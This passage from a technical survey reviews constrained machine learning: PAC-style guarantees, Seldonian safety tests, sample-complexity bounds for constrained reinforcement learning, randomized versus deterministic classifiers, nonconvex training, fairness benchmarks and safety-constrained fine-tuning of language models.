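Agarwal and colleagues' theorem also requires a looser limit on the sample than on the population, so that sampling error doesn't exclude the best permitted classifier. For two groups of 500 at 95% confidence, the theorem requires adding at least 0.28 to each demographic parity limit, even for the simplest possible family of classifiers. In their experiments, they tried values from 0.001 to 0.1.

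Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, give a general definition of what it means to learn under constraints. A family of models is "probably approximately correct constrained" (PACC) learnable if, for every ε and δ, enough samples make it possible to find a model with these properties, with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Its expected loss is within ε of the best permitted loss.
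- Each constraint on an average holds up to ε.
- Each constraint on individual cases holds except on a set of cases with probability at most ε.

This is an epsilon-solution for the whole population, so it can still violate the requirement. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) uses the same notion for requirements on individual inputs.

Chamon and Ribeiro prove that a family is learnable in this sense exactly when it is learnable without constraints. The number of samples they require is a constant times

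(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. It is 31 for a linear classifier with 30 features, so the formula gives 340,000 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ignoring the unspecified constant. Reducing δ to 0.001 adds about 12%, but reducing ε to 0.001 multiplies the number by 100.

Solving the problem on the sample with the limit unchanged does not seem to be enough, contrary to one part of the theorem. Suppose a bank has only two detectors and a limit of 5% on blocked honest payments. The better detector blocks exactly 5%, and the other blocks 3% but misses far more fraud. However large the sample is, the better detector blocks slightly more than 5% in roughly half of all samples, and training then rejects it. Loosening the sample limit a little, as Agarwal and colleagues do, solves this problem and fits the definition,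 which allows a violation of up to ε. The equivalence with ordinary learning therefore still holds, but it depends on that tolerance.

### Testing the model before release

Theorems about whole families of models tend to give large margins because they cover every model that training might produce. A separate test can give a smaller margin because it has to cover only the trained model.

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build this test into the learning algorithm. A Seldonian algorithm, which takes its name from a fictional character, must satisfy

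Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the random dataset and a(D) is the model that the algorithm returns. Their algorithms for regression and classification first split the data in two. They use one part to find a candidate model that performs well and seems likely to pass the test. On the other part, they compute an upper confidence bound on g for this candidate, using Hoeffding's inequality or Student's t-test. If the bound is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

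The guarantee doesn't require convexity, a Slater point or a theorem about the training method. If training goes badly, usually no model passes. Hoeffding's inequality gives an exact guarantee for bounded measurements. The t-test gives smaller margins but assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such reasonable but false assumptions quasi-Seldonian.

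They tested the approach by predicting the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their scores on nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the difference in average prediction error between men and women within 0.05, with approximately 95% probability. In a classification task on the same data, with 250 trials and δ = 0.05, only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five fairness definitions. Fairlearn, the software of Agarwal and colleagues, violated at least one, partly because it lacks a safety test, which a user could add.

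The guarantee applies to all runs, including those that return no model, which count as safe. It doesn't mean that 95% of the returned models are safe. Suppose every candidate slightly exceeds the limit, so that each has a 5% chance of passing. Out of 1,000 runs, about 50 would return a model, all of them unsafe, and the algorithm would still satisfy the definition with δ = 0.05.

Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee too. If a team trains another such candidate after each failure and tests it on fresh data, the chance that at least one of 14 passes is about 51%. The team could avoid this by dividing δ among the attempts it plans to make.

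### Applications to language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian approach to language models. One trained model scores how helpful a response is, and another, the cost model, scores how harmful it is. The aim is to maximise average helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a threshold.

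One approach trains a language model with a primal-dual method, under a constraint tightened by a multiple of the standard deviation of the harm scores. The multiple depends on the batch size and the size of the held-out test set, and it is increased because training compares many models on the same data. The model is released only if it passes a t-test on held-out prompts.

In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, 1,000 training prompts and δ = 0.1, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. The trials resampled the same data, so they were not independent. If they had been, zero failures in 30 would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. Every candidate passed the test, so the experiment shows that the tightened training produced safe candidates but doesn't show whether the test would catch unsafe ones.

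They tested their method on a model with 3 billion parameters at five thresholds, with one run per threshold, using 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. It produced a safe model at all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF, the earlier method it builds on, failed at the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's response less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. This suggests that the new method's responses are less harmful, but it is not conclusive.

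The guarantee covers the average score from the cost model, so it doesn't cover harm that the cost model overlooks. It also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase requests to evade detection, which would break this assumption.

An average can also meet its limit when a few examples fail badly. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share of failures instead. For each of 5,000 safety examples, they measure how much fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of the desired safe answer. A limit of 0.1 on the average drop would allow a drop of 2 on one example in twenty if the others stayed the same. Their constraint permits a drop of more than 0.1 on at most 5% of examples.

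A count has no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with an upper bound, like the hinge loss in Neyman–Pearson classification. With the settings used in the main experiments, the bound for an example with drop x is max(0, 1 + 10(x − 0.1)), which simplifies to max(0, 10x). Limiting the average of these values to 5% therefore limits the average drop to 0.005, counting improvements as zero. This version still constrains an average, but the limit is very strict, and gains on some prompts can't offset losses on others.

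Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, using sentiment classification, news classification and school mathematics tasks. Half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. They report that the method consistently outperformed existing defences. The constraint applies to the 5,000 training examples and doesn't guarantee a failure rate on new ones. A held-out test with 700 prompts, the number they used for evaluation, would have a one-sided Hoeffding margin of about 4.6 percentage points, almost as large as the 5% allowance.

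Other methods control errors while the model is in use. *SAFER* (2025) uses calibration data to decide how many answers to sample from a language model and which to filter out. On two question-answering datasets, the share of questions without an acceptable answer stayed below the computed bound for all five models tested. Filtering also removed some correct answers, because no available measure of uncertainty perfectly separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

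*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) resembles mixing with a Slater point. It combines a safe policy, known to have acceptable risk, with an optimised policy whose risk is unknown. A single parameter moves the combined policy from the safe one towards the optimised one, and calibration data determine how far it can go. Because earlier policies produced those data, the method reweights the data to estimate the new policy's risk. Unlike a Slater point, the safe policy doesn't have to meet the limit with a margin.

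### What strict feasibility costs in reinforcement learning

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) works out how many more samples constrained reinforcement learning needs when the constraint must be met with no tolerance. The problem has S states and A actions, and the learner can query a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, so the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ). The constraint requires a second kind of reward, such as one for each step without a collision, to reach a given total. The Slater constant ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can exceed that requirement.

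Ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are:

| Requirement on the returned policy | Samples |
|---|---|
| Relaxed: violation of at most ε | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Strict: no violation | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) |

The relaxed problem needs no more samples than one without a constraint. The strict problem needs more by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ζ)², where γ is the discount factor and ζ is the margin by which the safest policy exceeds the requirement. If γ = 0.99, discounted totals can reach 100, and the strict problem needs 100 times as many samples when the margin is 10 and 10,000 times as many when it is 1.

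The extra factor comes from tightening the limit. A stricter limit lowers the reward in proportion to λ*, which can be as large as about 1/((1 − γ)ζ). To lose no more than ε of reward, the learner can tighten the limit only by an amount of order ε(1 − γ)ζ. It must then estimate the constraint value to within that amount, and the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. In the example with a margin of 10, the learner must estimate the constraint value ten times as accurately as the reward.

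Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid needing these extra samples in the worst case. In their hard examples, a tiny error in the estimated constraint value makes the best policy look infeasible, and the permitted alternatives have much lower reward. Chamon and Ribeiro's definition of learning tolerates small violations, which is why constrained learning can be as easy as ordinary learning under that definition.

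The strict version doesn't always take more computation. The bound on the number of planning rounds grows like 1/ε⁴ for the relaxed version and 1/ε² for the strict one, although the strict bound also grows like 1/ζ⁴. The strict version uses ζ to cap the multiplier, whereas the relaxed version has to work for any ζ and sets a cap of order 1/ε.

The same pattern appears in later work on other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) covers learners that have no simulator and must act in the real environment. For episodes of H steps, the sample bounds are SAH³/ε² for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers long-run averages without discounting. Its strict version tightens the limit by εζ/32, and the number of samples again grows as 1/(ε²ζ²). With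 ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.2, the limit moves by about 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

With several constraints, a single policy must meet all of them with a margin. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) takes each policy's smallest margin across the constraints and defines ζ as the largest of these values. A warehouse robot might easily avoid collisions by moving slowly, or save its battery by taking short cuts through busy aisles. If no policy does both by a wide margin, ζ is small and meeting the constraints strictly takes many samples.

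### Staying within the limit during training

These theorems guarantee strict feasibility only for the policy that the algorithm returns. The policies it tries during learning may still violate the limit, which is harmless in a simulator but not in a real warehouse.

Such violations can be frequent. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, tracked a primal-dual method on a problem with several fairness constraints. After accuracy settled, each constraint but one was violated in 30% to 45% of iterations, and the model violated at least one constraint in 85% of iterations. Stopping at an arbitrary iteration would therefore usually have produced a model that broke some limit.

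If only the returned model has to meet the limit, extra steps on the constraints can bring each iterate closer to meeting it. The algorithm in *Randomized Feasibility Methods for Constrained Optimization with Adaptive Step Sizes* takes several constraint steps after every loss step. Each constraint step picks one constraint at random and, if the model violates it, moves the model far enough to remove the violation under a linear approximation of the constraint. The expected distance to the feasible set shrinks geometrically with the number of constraint steps. With 100 constraints and the other constants equal to 1, about 920 steps guarantee that the expected distance falls to 1% of its starting value. The iterates may still be slightly infeasible.

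Entesari and Fazlyab try to prevent violations from the start. The model before fine-tuning has no drop on any safety example, so it is a Slater point with a margin of 0.05. At each step, their method takes the direction d closest to the ordinary training direction that satisfies

∇g(w)·d ≤ −κg(w).

When the model is far inside the limit, this condition rarely changes the step. At the limit, where g(w) = 0, it rules out any direction that increases g. If the steps were infinitely small and the measurements exact, the model would never leave the feasible set.

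In practice, each step has a length η, and the experiments set κ = 1/η. Under the linear approximation of g, a step of ηd can then use up the whole remaining margin. If g curves upwards, its actual value can end up above zero. Random batches add further errors, which Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge can cause violations. To counter this, they add a buffer ρ to the measured value of g, which tightens the limit at every step, but they don't derive how large ρ must be for a given probability of staying feasible. Lu and Xiao's guarantee for noisy losses, which holds in every run, also covers only the output.

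If a safe policy is already in use, the learner can avoid trying out unsafe ones. Thomas and colleagues did this in a simulation of type 1 diabetes, where the policy calculates insulin doses before meals. Their algorithm used only data from the existing policy to estimate how other policies would perform, and it changed the treatment only if a new policy passed a safety test. The test required that, with high probability, low blood sugar would be no more prevalent than under the existing policy. In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more prevalent, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more prevalent, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

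Mixing can also protect users while training continues. If the bank knows a Slater point w_s and can measure g exactly, it can deploy a mixture of the current model and w_s at every step while it continues to train the unmixed model. If the current model exceeds the limit by 0.05 and w_s is 0.1 below it, the mixture needs a weight of 1/3 on w_s. When the bank estimates g from a sample, it has to add a sampling margin to the measured violation, and that margin must hold for every model it deploys. For 1,000 successive models, each tested on 50,000 new people per group, the sampling margin for parity is about 0.021, compared with 0.013 for a single model.

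## Do the guarantees survive when the model is a neural network?

The theorems about averaged models assume that f and g are convex in the parameters. Even a neural network with only two weights, a and b, breaks that assumption. Suppose the network outputs abx for an input x, and the correct output is x. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the correct output, but their average is (0, 0), which makes the network output zero for every input.

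Suppose the limit on the error is g(w) = (ab − 1)² − 0.1 ≤ 0. Both original settings meet it, with g = −0.1, but their average violates it, with g = 0.9. If g were convex, Jensen's inequality would guarantee that g is −0.1 or lower at the average.

The proof for the switching gradient method also uses convexity, to show that every constraint step brings the model closer to w*, and this fails too. At (0, 0) the gradient of g is zero although the limit is far from met, so a constraint step doesn't move the model. A run that starts at (0.5, −0.5) with small steps moves straight toward this point and stays there.

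In larger networks, reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ orderings. Averaging the parameters of two orderings generally gives a different function, which is not guaranteed to be a good one.

### Drawing a model at random

A randomised classifier avoids the problem because its expected loss and constraint value are weighted averages of its member models' values, regardless of the models' internal structure. Drawing (1, 1) or (−1, −1) at random gives the correct output every time.

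That still leaves those means to be bounded, and gradient steps no longer guarantee a bound. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, replace them with an assumption about training. For any prices on the constraints, a training routine must return a model whose Lagrangian is within some amount τ of the lowest possible. The multipliers follow ordinary gradient steps, and their sum is capped at B. After T rounds, the random model's expected loss exceeds that of the best feasible model by at most

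ε = τ + BC√(2/T),

where C bounds the length of the vector of constraint values. Its expected constraint values are at most ε/(B − λ̄), where λ̄ is the sum of the average multipliers. With B = 10, C = 0.1, τ = 0.005 and 80,000 rounds, ε is 0.01. If λ̄ is 2.5, the violation is then at most 0.0013.

More rounds can't bring ε below τ, and nobody can normally check the value of τ for a neural network. The algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues depends on the same kind of training routine. In practice, Cotter and colleagues use stochastic gradient descent, which they acknowledge has no guarantee on nonconvex problems.

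Without convexity, multipliers alone may never lead to a good single model. Let w lie between 0 and 1, with loss f(w) = −w² and limit g(w) = w − 0.5 ≤ 0. The best feasible model is w = 0.5, with a loss of −0.25. But the Lagrangian −w² + λ(w − 0.5) is concave in w, so its minimum is always at an end of the interval, at w = 1 if λ is below 1 and at w = 0 if λ is above 1. Drawing 0 or 1 with equal probability meets the limit on average and has an expected loss of −0.5, which is better than any single feasible model, but half the draws exceed the limit by 0.5.

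### Sparse mixtures and proxy constraints

A mixture of thousands of networks is impractical, but it can be reduced to at most m + 1 networks, where m is the number of constraints. Cotter and colleagues measure the loss and constraint values of each of the T saved models, then use a linear program to find the probabilities that minimize expected loss while meeting the tolerance. A linear program with T unknowns has an optimal solution at a corner, where at least T of its conditions hold with equality. One of these conditions requires the probabilities to add up to one, and at most m are limits on the metrics. The others each set a probability to zero, so at least T − m − 1 models drop out.

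The equal-probability mixture is one of the candidates, so the sparse mixture is at least as good on the training data. With a single limit, two models are enough, as in the bank example, where the best mixture uses only detectors A and B.

The same paper deals with constraints that have no useful gradient, such as selection rates. In its "proxy-Lagrangian", one player trains the model using a smooth upper bound on each constraint. The other sets the penalty weights using the real constraint, which works because this player needs only the constraint's value, not its gradient. A constraint's weight therefore stops rising once the real limit is met, even if the smooth bound overstates the violation.

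The two players no longer have exactly opposite goals, so the usual equilibrium is hard to find. A weaker equilibrium is enough, provided the price player couldn't have done better by consistently moving weight from one constraint to another. The resulting mixture nearly meets the real limits in expectation. Its loss guarantee is weaker because it holds only relative to models that satisfy the stricter smooth constraints.

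Cotter and colleagues tested this on the Adult income data with linear models. For each of four groups, the share of high earners whom the model identified had to be at least 95% of the overall share. The table gives test results for the two groups that fell short without constraints. Each constrained mixture contains three of the 100 models saved during training.

| Training | Error | Ratio for women | Ratio for Black people |
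|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Smooth bound for both players | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Smooth bound for the model player only | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Using the smooth bound for both players overshot the requirement and raised the error. The proxy version did not measurably reduce accuracy. It met the limits on the training data but missed them slightly on the test data because of sampling, not optimisation.

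The other experiment trained a neural network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits under four kinds of image corruption, aiming to minimise the worst of the four losses. The method allows randomising over several saved networks, but here the linear program put all the probability on one. That network's test errors were between 1.62% and 1.67%, compared with 1.75% to 1.92% for the last iterate of ordinary training.

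### Objections to random decisions

A randomised classifier can accept one applicant and reject another with identical data. Someone who is rejected can also try again and may be accepted. The bank's mixture uses detector A for a quarter of payments, so a payment that A blocks and B allows gets through with probability 3/4. A fraudster who tries such a payment twice succeeds at least once with probability 15/16.

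Elenter and colleagues add that the user has to store a growing list of models, and that random decisions are harder to explain. Sparse mixtures largely solve the storage problem but don't make decisions easier to explain, since the random draw may still be the reason for a rejection.

Cotter and colleagues suggest turning the mixture into a single deterministic classifier by weighted voting or by averaging the outputs, but they give no guarantee for either method. Weighted voting doesn't help the bank, because detector B has three quarters of the weight and wins every vote. The bank would again miss 20% of fraud, instead of the mixture's 17.5%.

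*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) fixes the multipliers at their averages and trains one more classifier. The paper acknowledges that a deterministic classifier may be less accurate or may mildly violate the fairness constraint. There is no guarantee in general that the violation will be mild. At the bank's optimal multiplier of 2.5, detectors A and B have the same Lagrangian value, so the extra training run could return A, which exceeds the limit by three percentage points.

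Another option is to compute the "random" draw from the applicant's own data with a fixed formula. Identical applicants then always get the same decision, and reapplying with the same data doesn't change it. But a formula that scrambles the data well can give opposite decisions to two people whose data differ in one digit. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) discusses an earlier deterministic construction that typically gives similar individuals very different predictions.

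A classifier can avoid most of that by drawing one random threshold for everyone and accepting each applicant whose acceptance probability exceeds it. But the selection rate then depends on the draw. If every applicant has an acceptance probability of 0.4, the classifier accepts either everyone or no one.

Sometimes randomness can't be removed without a loss. Suppose 20% of applicants have identical data and the best mixture selects half of that group. A deterministic classifier must select the whole group or none of it. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) shows that randomised classifiers can systematically outperform deterministic ones when many people share a score. It also shows that only decisions at the threshold need to be randomised, so most people's decisions can stay deterministic. If scores vary continuously, the group exactly at the threshold has probability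 zero and the advantage disappears.

### Settling for a stationary point

Those who want a single model can accept a weaker guarantee instead. Finding a model with nearly the lowest loss is intractable for nonconvex problems in general, so theorems are stated for stationary points, where no small permitted step would reduce the loss to first order. If w is inside its simple outer region, the gradient of f plus λ times the gradient of g is zero at such a point for some λ ≥ 0, with λ = 0 unless the metric is exactly at its limit.

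The theory covers weakly convex losses, which become convex when one adds (ρ/2)‖w‖² for some constant ρ. The two-weight network's loss, (ab − 1)², is weakly convex if the weights a and b stay between −2 and 2, because adding 5(a² + b²) makes it convex there.

Kinks make it hard to recognise a point that is close to stationary. The function |w| has slope 1 at w = 0.001, the same as at w = 1,000, although the minimum is right next to the first point. Huang and Lin (2023), in *Oracle Complexity of Single-Loop Switching Subgradient Methods*, therefore measure the distance from w to its proximal point. When g is convex, this is the feasible point y that minimises

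f(y) + (r/2)‖y − w‖²,

where r is larger than ρ. The quadratic term makes this problem strongly convex, so it has exactly one solution ŵ. If w is within ε of ŵ, then ŵ is feasible and its gradients balance to within rε. Huang and Lin call such a w nearly ε-stationary. For |w| with r = 1, the proximal point of 0.001 is 0, so the distance is 0.001, as one would hope.

With exact data, the ordinary switching rule provably finds such a point in on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps. The proof still tracks squared distances, but to ŵ instead of w*. The strongly convex problem adds a term of at least (r − ρ)‖w − ŵ‖², so the squared distance falls like 1/√T and the distance falls only like T^(−1/4). Unlike the convex theorem for switching, this theorem needs a Slater point to keep the multiplier bounded. If G, ρ and the diameter of the region are all 1, r is 2 and the Slater margin is 0.5, the stated bound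 for ε = 0.1 is about 3.1 million steps. The output is a randomly chosen iterate from the loss steps, because the average of several stationary points need not be stationary.

If g is only weakly convex, the algorithm can get stuck outside the limit, as the two-weight network does at (0, 0). Huang and Lin prevent this by starting from a feasible model and scaling each constraint step to the size of the violation. They also assume that every nearly feasible model has a strictly feasible one close enough to it. No iterate then exceeds the limit by more than ε². The assumption holds for their linear classifier with a smooth parity limit but is harder to check for a deep network.

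Noise in g greatly increases the number of samples needed. Huang and Lin's method needs about 1/ε⁴ samples at each of 1/ε⁴ steps, or 1/ε⁸ in total. Upadhyay and colleagues reduced this to 1/ε⁶ in 2026 by using STORM to update the constraint estimate from one step to the next. For ε = 0.1, that is a million samples instead of 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their running average alone doesn't improve on 1/ε⁸.

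The 2026 result requires a convex constraint, which excludes most metrics of a neural network's output. It is also an improvement only among switching methods, because *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints* (2025) had already reached 1/ε⁶ with a penalty method that allows weakly convex constraints, and more complicated methods with nested loops had done so earlier.

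Many networks have losses that aren't even weakly convex. One common cause is the ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). If a network outputs max(0, w) and the correct answer is 1, the slope of its squared loss drops from 0 to −2 as w rises past 0. A convex function's slope never falls, and adding a quadratic can't remove a sudden drop. Smooth activation functions avoid this problem as long as the weights stay bounded.

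Stationarity also does not bound the optimality gap f(w) − f*. Suppose the two-weight network minimises (ab − 1)² subject to a ≤ 2. The point (0, 0) is feasible and exactly stationary, so it passes the test for every ε, but its loss is 1 and the best loss is 0. A small random push would dislodge the model from this point, but it might not dislodge one from a poor local minimum, which also passes the test.

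### When a single model from dual training is good enough

Elenter and colleagues bound the gap itself by analyzing functions instead of parameters. The two-weight network computes cx with c = ab, and the loss (c − 1)² is convex in c. Both good parameter settings give c = 1, so the average of their two functions also has c = 1. Squared error and cross-entropy are likewise convex in a network's outputs, though not in its weights.

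They imagine a convex class of functions that contains everything the network can compute, and compare the network with the best feasible function in that class. Their main assumptions are:

- The loss and the constraints are convex and smooth in the outputs, with Lipschitz constant M and smoothness constant β. The loss is also strongly convex, with constant μ.
- Some function in the class satisfies the constraints with a margin, even after a tightening that depends on the trained models.
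- For every function in the class, some setting of the network's weights comes within a distance ν of it.
- The constraints' gradients at the best function are linearly independent, with a constant σ that measures how far they are from being dependent.

Strong convexity removes the need to randomise. For each set of multipliers, only one function minimises the Lagrangian, so very different functions can't tie as the bank's detectors A and B do. A rich network must come close to that function.

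Suppose a network minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers of its own problem. The theorem states that each of its m constraint values differs from that of the best function by at most

M(1 + (Mβ/(σμ))(1 + Δ)) × √(2mMν(1 + Λ)/μ).

Here Λ is the sum of the network's optimal multipliers, and Δ is the larger of Λ and the corresponding sum for the function class. The best function meets every limit, so this bound also applies to the violation. The bound on the loss has a similar form, with extra terms that grow with the multipliers. Both bounds tighten as the network gets richer and loosen as the limits get stricter.

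If there is one constraint and all the other constants are 1, the bound is 6√ν, so a network that comes within ν = 0.0001 of every function could still violate the limit by 0.06. Because ν is usually unknown, the theorem explains why large networks can do well without randomisation but can't be used to certify that a particular network does.

Training errors enter under the same square root. If each training run ends 0.01 above the lowest Lagrangian, that alone raises the bound to about 0.42 with these constants. The convergence result applies to the multipliers with the best dual value during the run, which may not be the last ones. As stated, the independence assumption excludes a parity-gap limit written as two inequalities, because their gradients are exact opposites. This may be fixable, since only one of the two can bind when the permitted gap is positive.

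The experiment trained a two-layer network on the COMPAS data on reoffending. The constraints limited how much a prediction could change when the person's recorded gender or race changed. The last iterate and a random draw from the iterates had similar accuracy and constraint values. When Elenter and colleagues made the network richer, the largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten. This fits the theorem, but it doesn't mean the last iterate was feasible, since small violations can still be very common.

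### A benchmark on census data

In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published convergence proofs and found no algorithm with guarantees for noisy losses and constraints that are nonconvex and nonsmooth in the way neural networks are. They compared several methods on a problem of this kind.

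Their main test used census records of 17,917 people in Oklahoma. A ReLU network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. The constraint limited the difference between the average losses for white and non-white people. They tested four constrained methods:

- Stochastic Ghost, which solves a small quadratic program on random samples at each step
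- a plain augmented Lagrangian
- SSL-ALM, a smoothed augmented Lagrangian whose original analysis covers only linear constraints
- Huang and Lin's switching method, with separate step sizes for the loss and the constraint.

The table shows means over ten runs on the test data. Lower is better in every column. Independence measures departures from demographic parity, separation measures departures from equalized odds, and sufficiency compares true outcomes among people with the same prediction.

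| Method | Wrong predictions | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.209 | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.061 |
| Fairness penalty | 0.211 | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.056 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.239 | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.057 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.244 | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.221 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.223 | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.046 |
| Switching | 0.212 | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.066 |

SSL-ALM improved all three fairness measures but raised the share of wrong predictions by 1.4 percentage points. The plain augmented Lagrangian had the smallest difference in selection rates, but its sufficiency score was far worse than the 0.057 it had on the training data.

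Kliachkin and colleagues report that the switching method satisfied the training constraint better than any other method, yet its fairness scores were no better than those of the unconstrained network. They attribute those scores to the method favouring the loss over the constraint, but this doesn't fit their own description of the training runs. A likelier explanation is that equal average losses don't imply equal selection rates. Under the paper's formula, the independence score for two groups is half the gap in their selection rates, so even SSL-ALM left a gap of about 17 percentage points.

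In a test on data from Virginia, the constraints covered five groups defined by marital status. Without constraints, the network broke the limits for widowed, divorced and never-married people. Training with a penalty met every limit on the training data but eventually broke the one for divorced people on the test data. Stochastic Ghost, SSL-ALM and switching stayed within the limits and performed comparably to the penalty overall. The penalty's results also depended heavily on its weight, which had to be tuned beforehand, while SSL-ALM was much less sensitive to its settings.

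These networks are small enough to train on a laptop, and the researchers tuned each method on validation data. The benchmark shows that constrained training can work even when no theorem guarantees it, but it doesn't show which method would do best on a much larger model.

### Language models under a safety limit

When developers fine-tune a language model for helpfulness under a limit on its average safety score, they often penalise it for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

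If the model could give any probability to any response, this would be a convex problem with an explicit solution for each λ. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by

exp((helpfulness + λ × safety)/β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to a risky answer, with helpfulness 1 and safety −1, and a cautious one, with helpfulness 0 and safety 1. The average safety score must be at least zero. With β = 1 and λ = 0, the risky answer gets a probability of 73%, and the average safety score is −0.46. At λ = 0.5 both answers get 50%, and the limit is met exactly.

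*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this formula to find the best λ before training the model. The dual function, which gives the best Lagrangian value for each λ, is explicit, smooth and convex, so finding λ is easy. Ordinary fine-tuning with that fixed λ then produces the model. However, a real network may be unable to match the ideal policy, which is the method's weak point.

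*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) describes a method that updates the model and the multipliers together. Each round, the method computes a trial policy and trial multipliers from the previous trial values, then uses the new trial values for the real update. This damps the oscillation that can keep the last iterate of a primal-dual method from converging.

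For ideal policies, Li and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges to the optimal solution. They assume that scores are bounded, that some policy meets every limit with a margin, and that the reference model gives every possible response a positive probability. For real networks, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. Its size depends on the errors in the estimates and on how well the network can represent the required policies. Longer training doesn't remove the part that comes from imperfect representation.

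Their example of standard updates failing is a game like the circling one, but it omits the penalty for moving away from the reference model. That penalty makes the best policy for each λ unique, so standard updates may behave better in practice than the example suggests.

Some methods instead train the model almost to completion for each value of λ before updating λ. When λ is nearly optimal, theory bounds the resulting model's optimality gap and constraint violation, again up to an error that depends on the network. Li and colleagues point out that the repeated training takes a lot of computation and that each run still solves a nonconvex problem only approximately.

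To calculate a number from any of these results for a particular language model, a developer would need to know how far the network is from the ideal policy. That distance is as hard to measure as ν in Elenter and colleagues' theorem. A held-out safety test, like the one Chittepu and colleagues used, doesn't require knowing the distance, but it doesn't bound how much less helpful the model is than the best permitted one.
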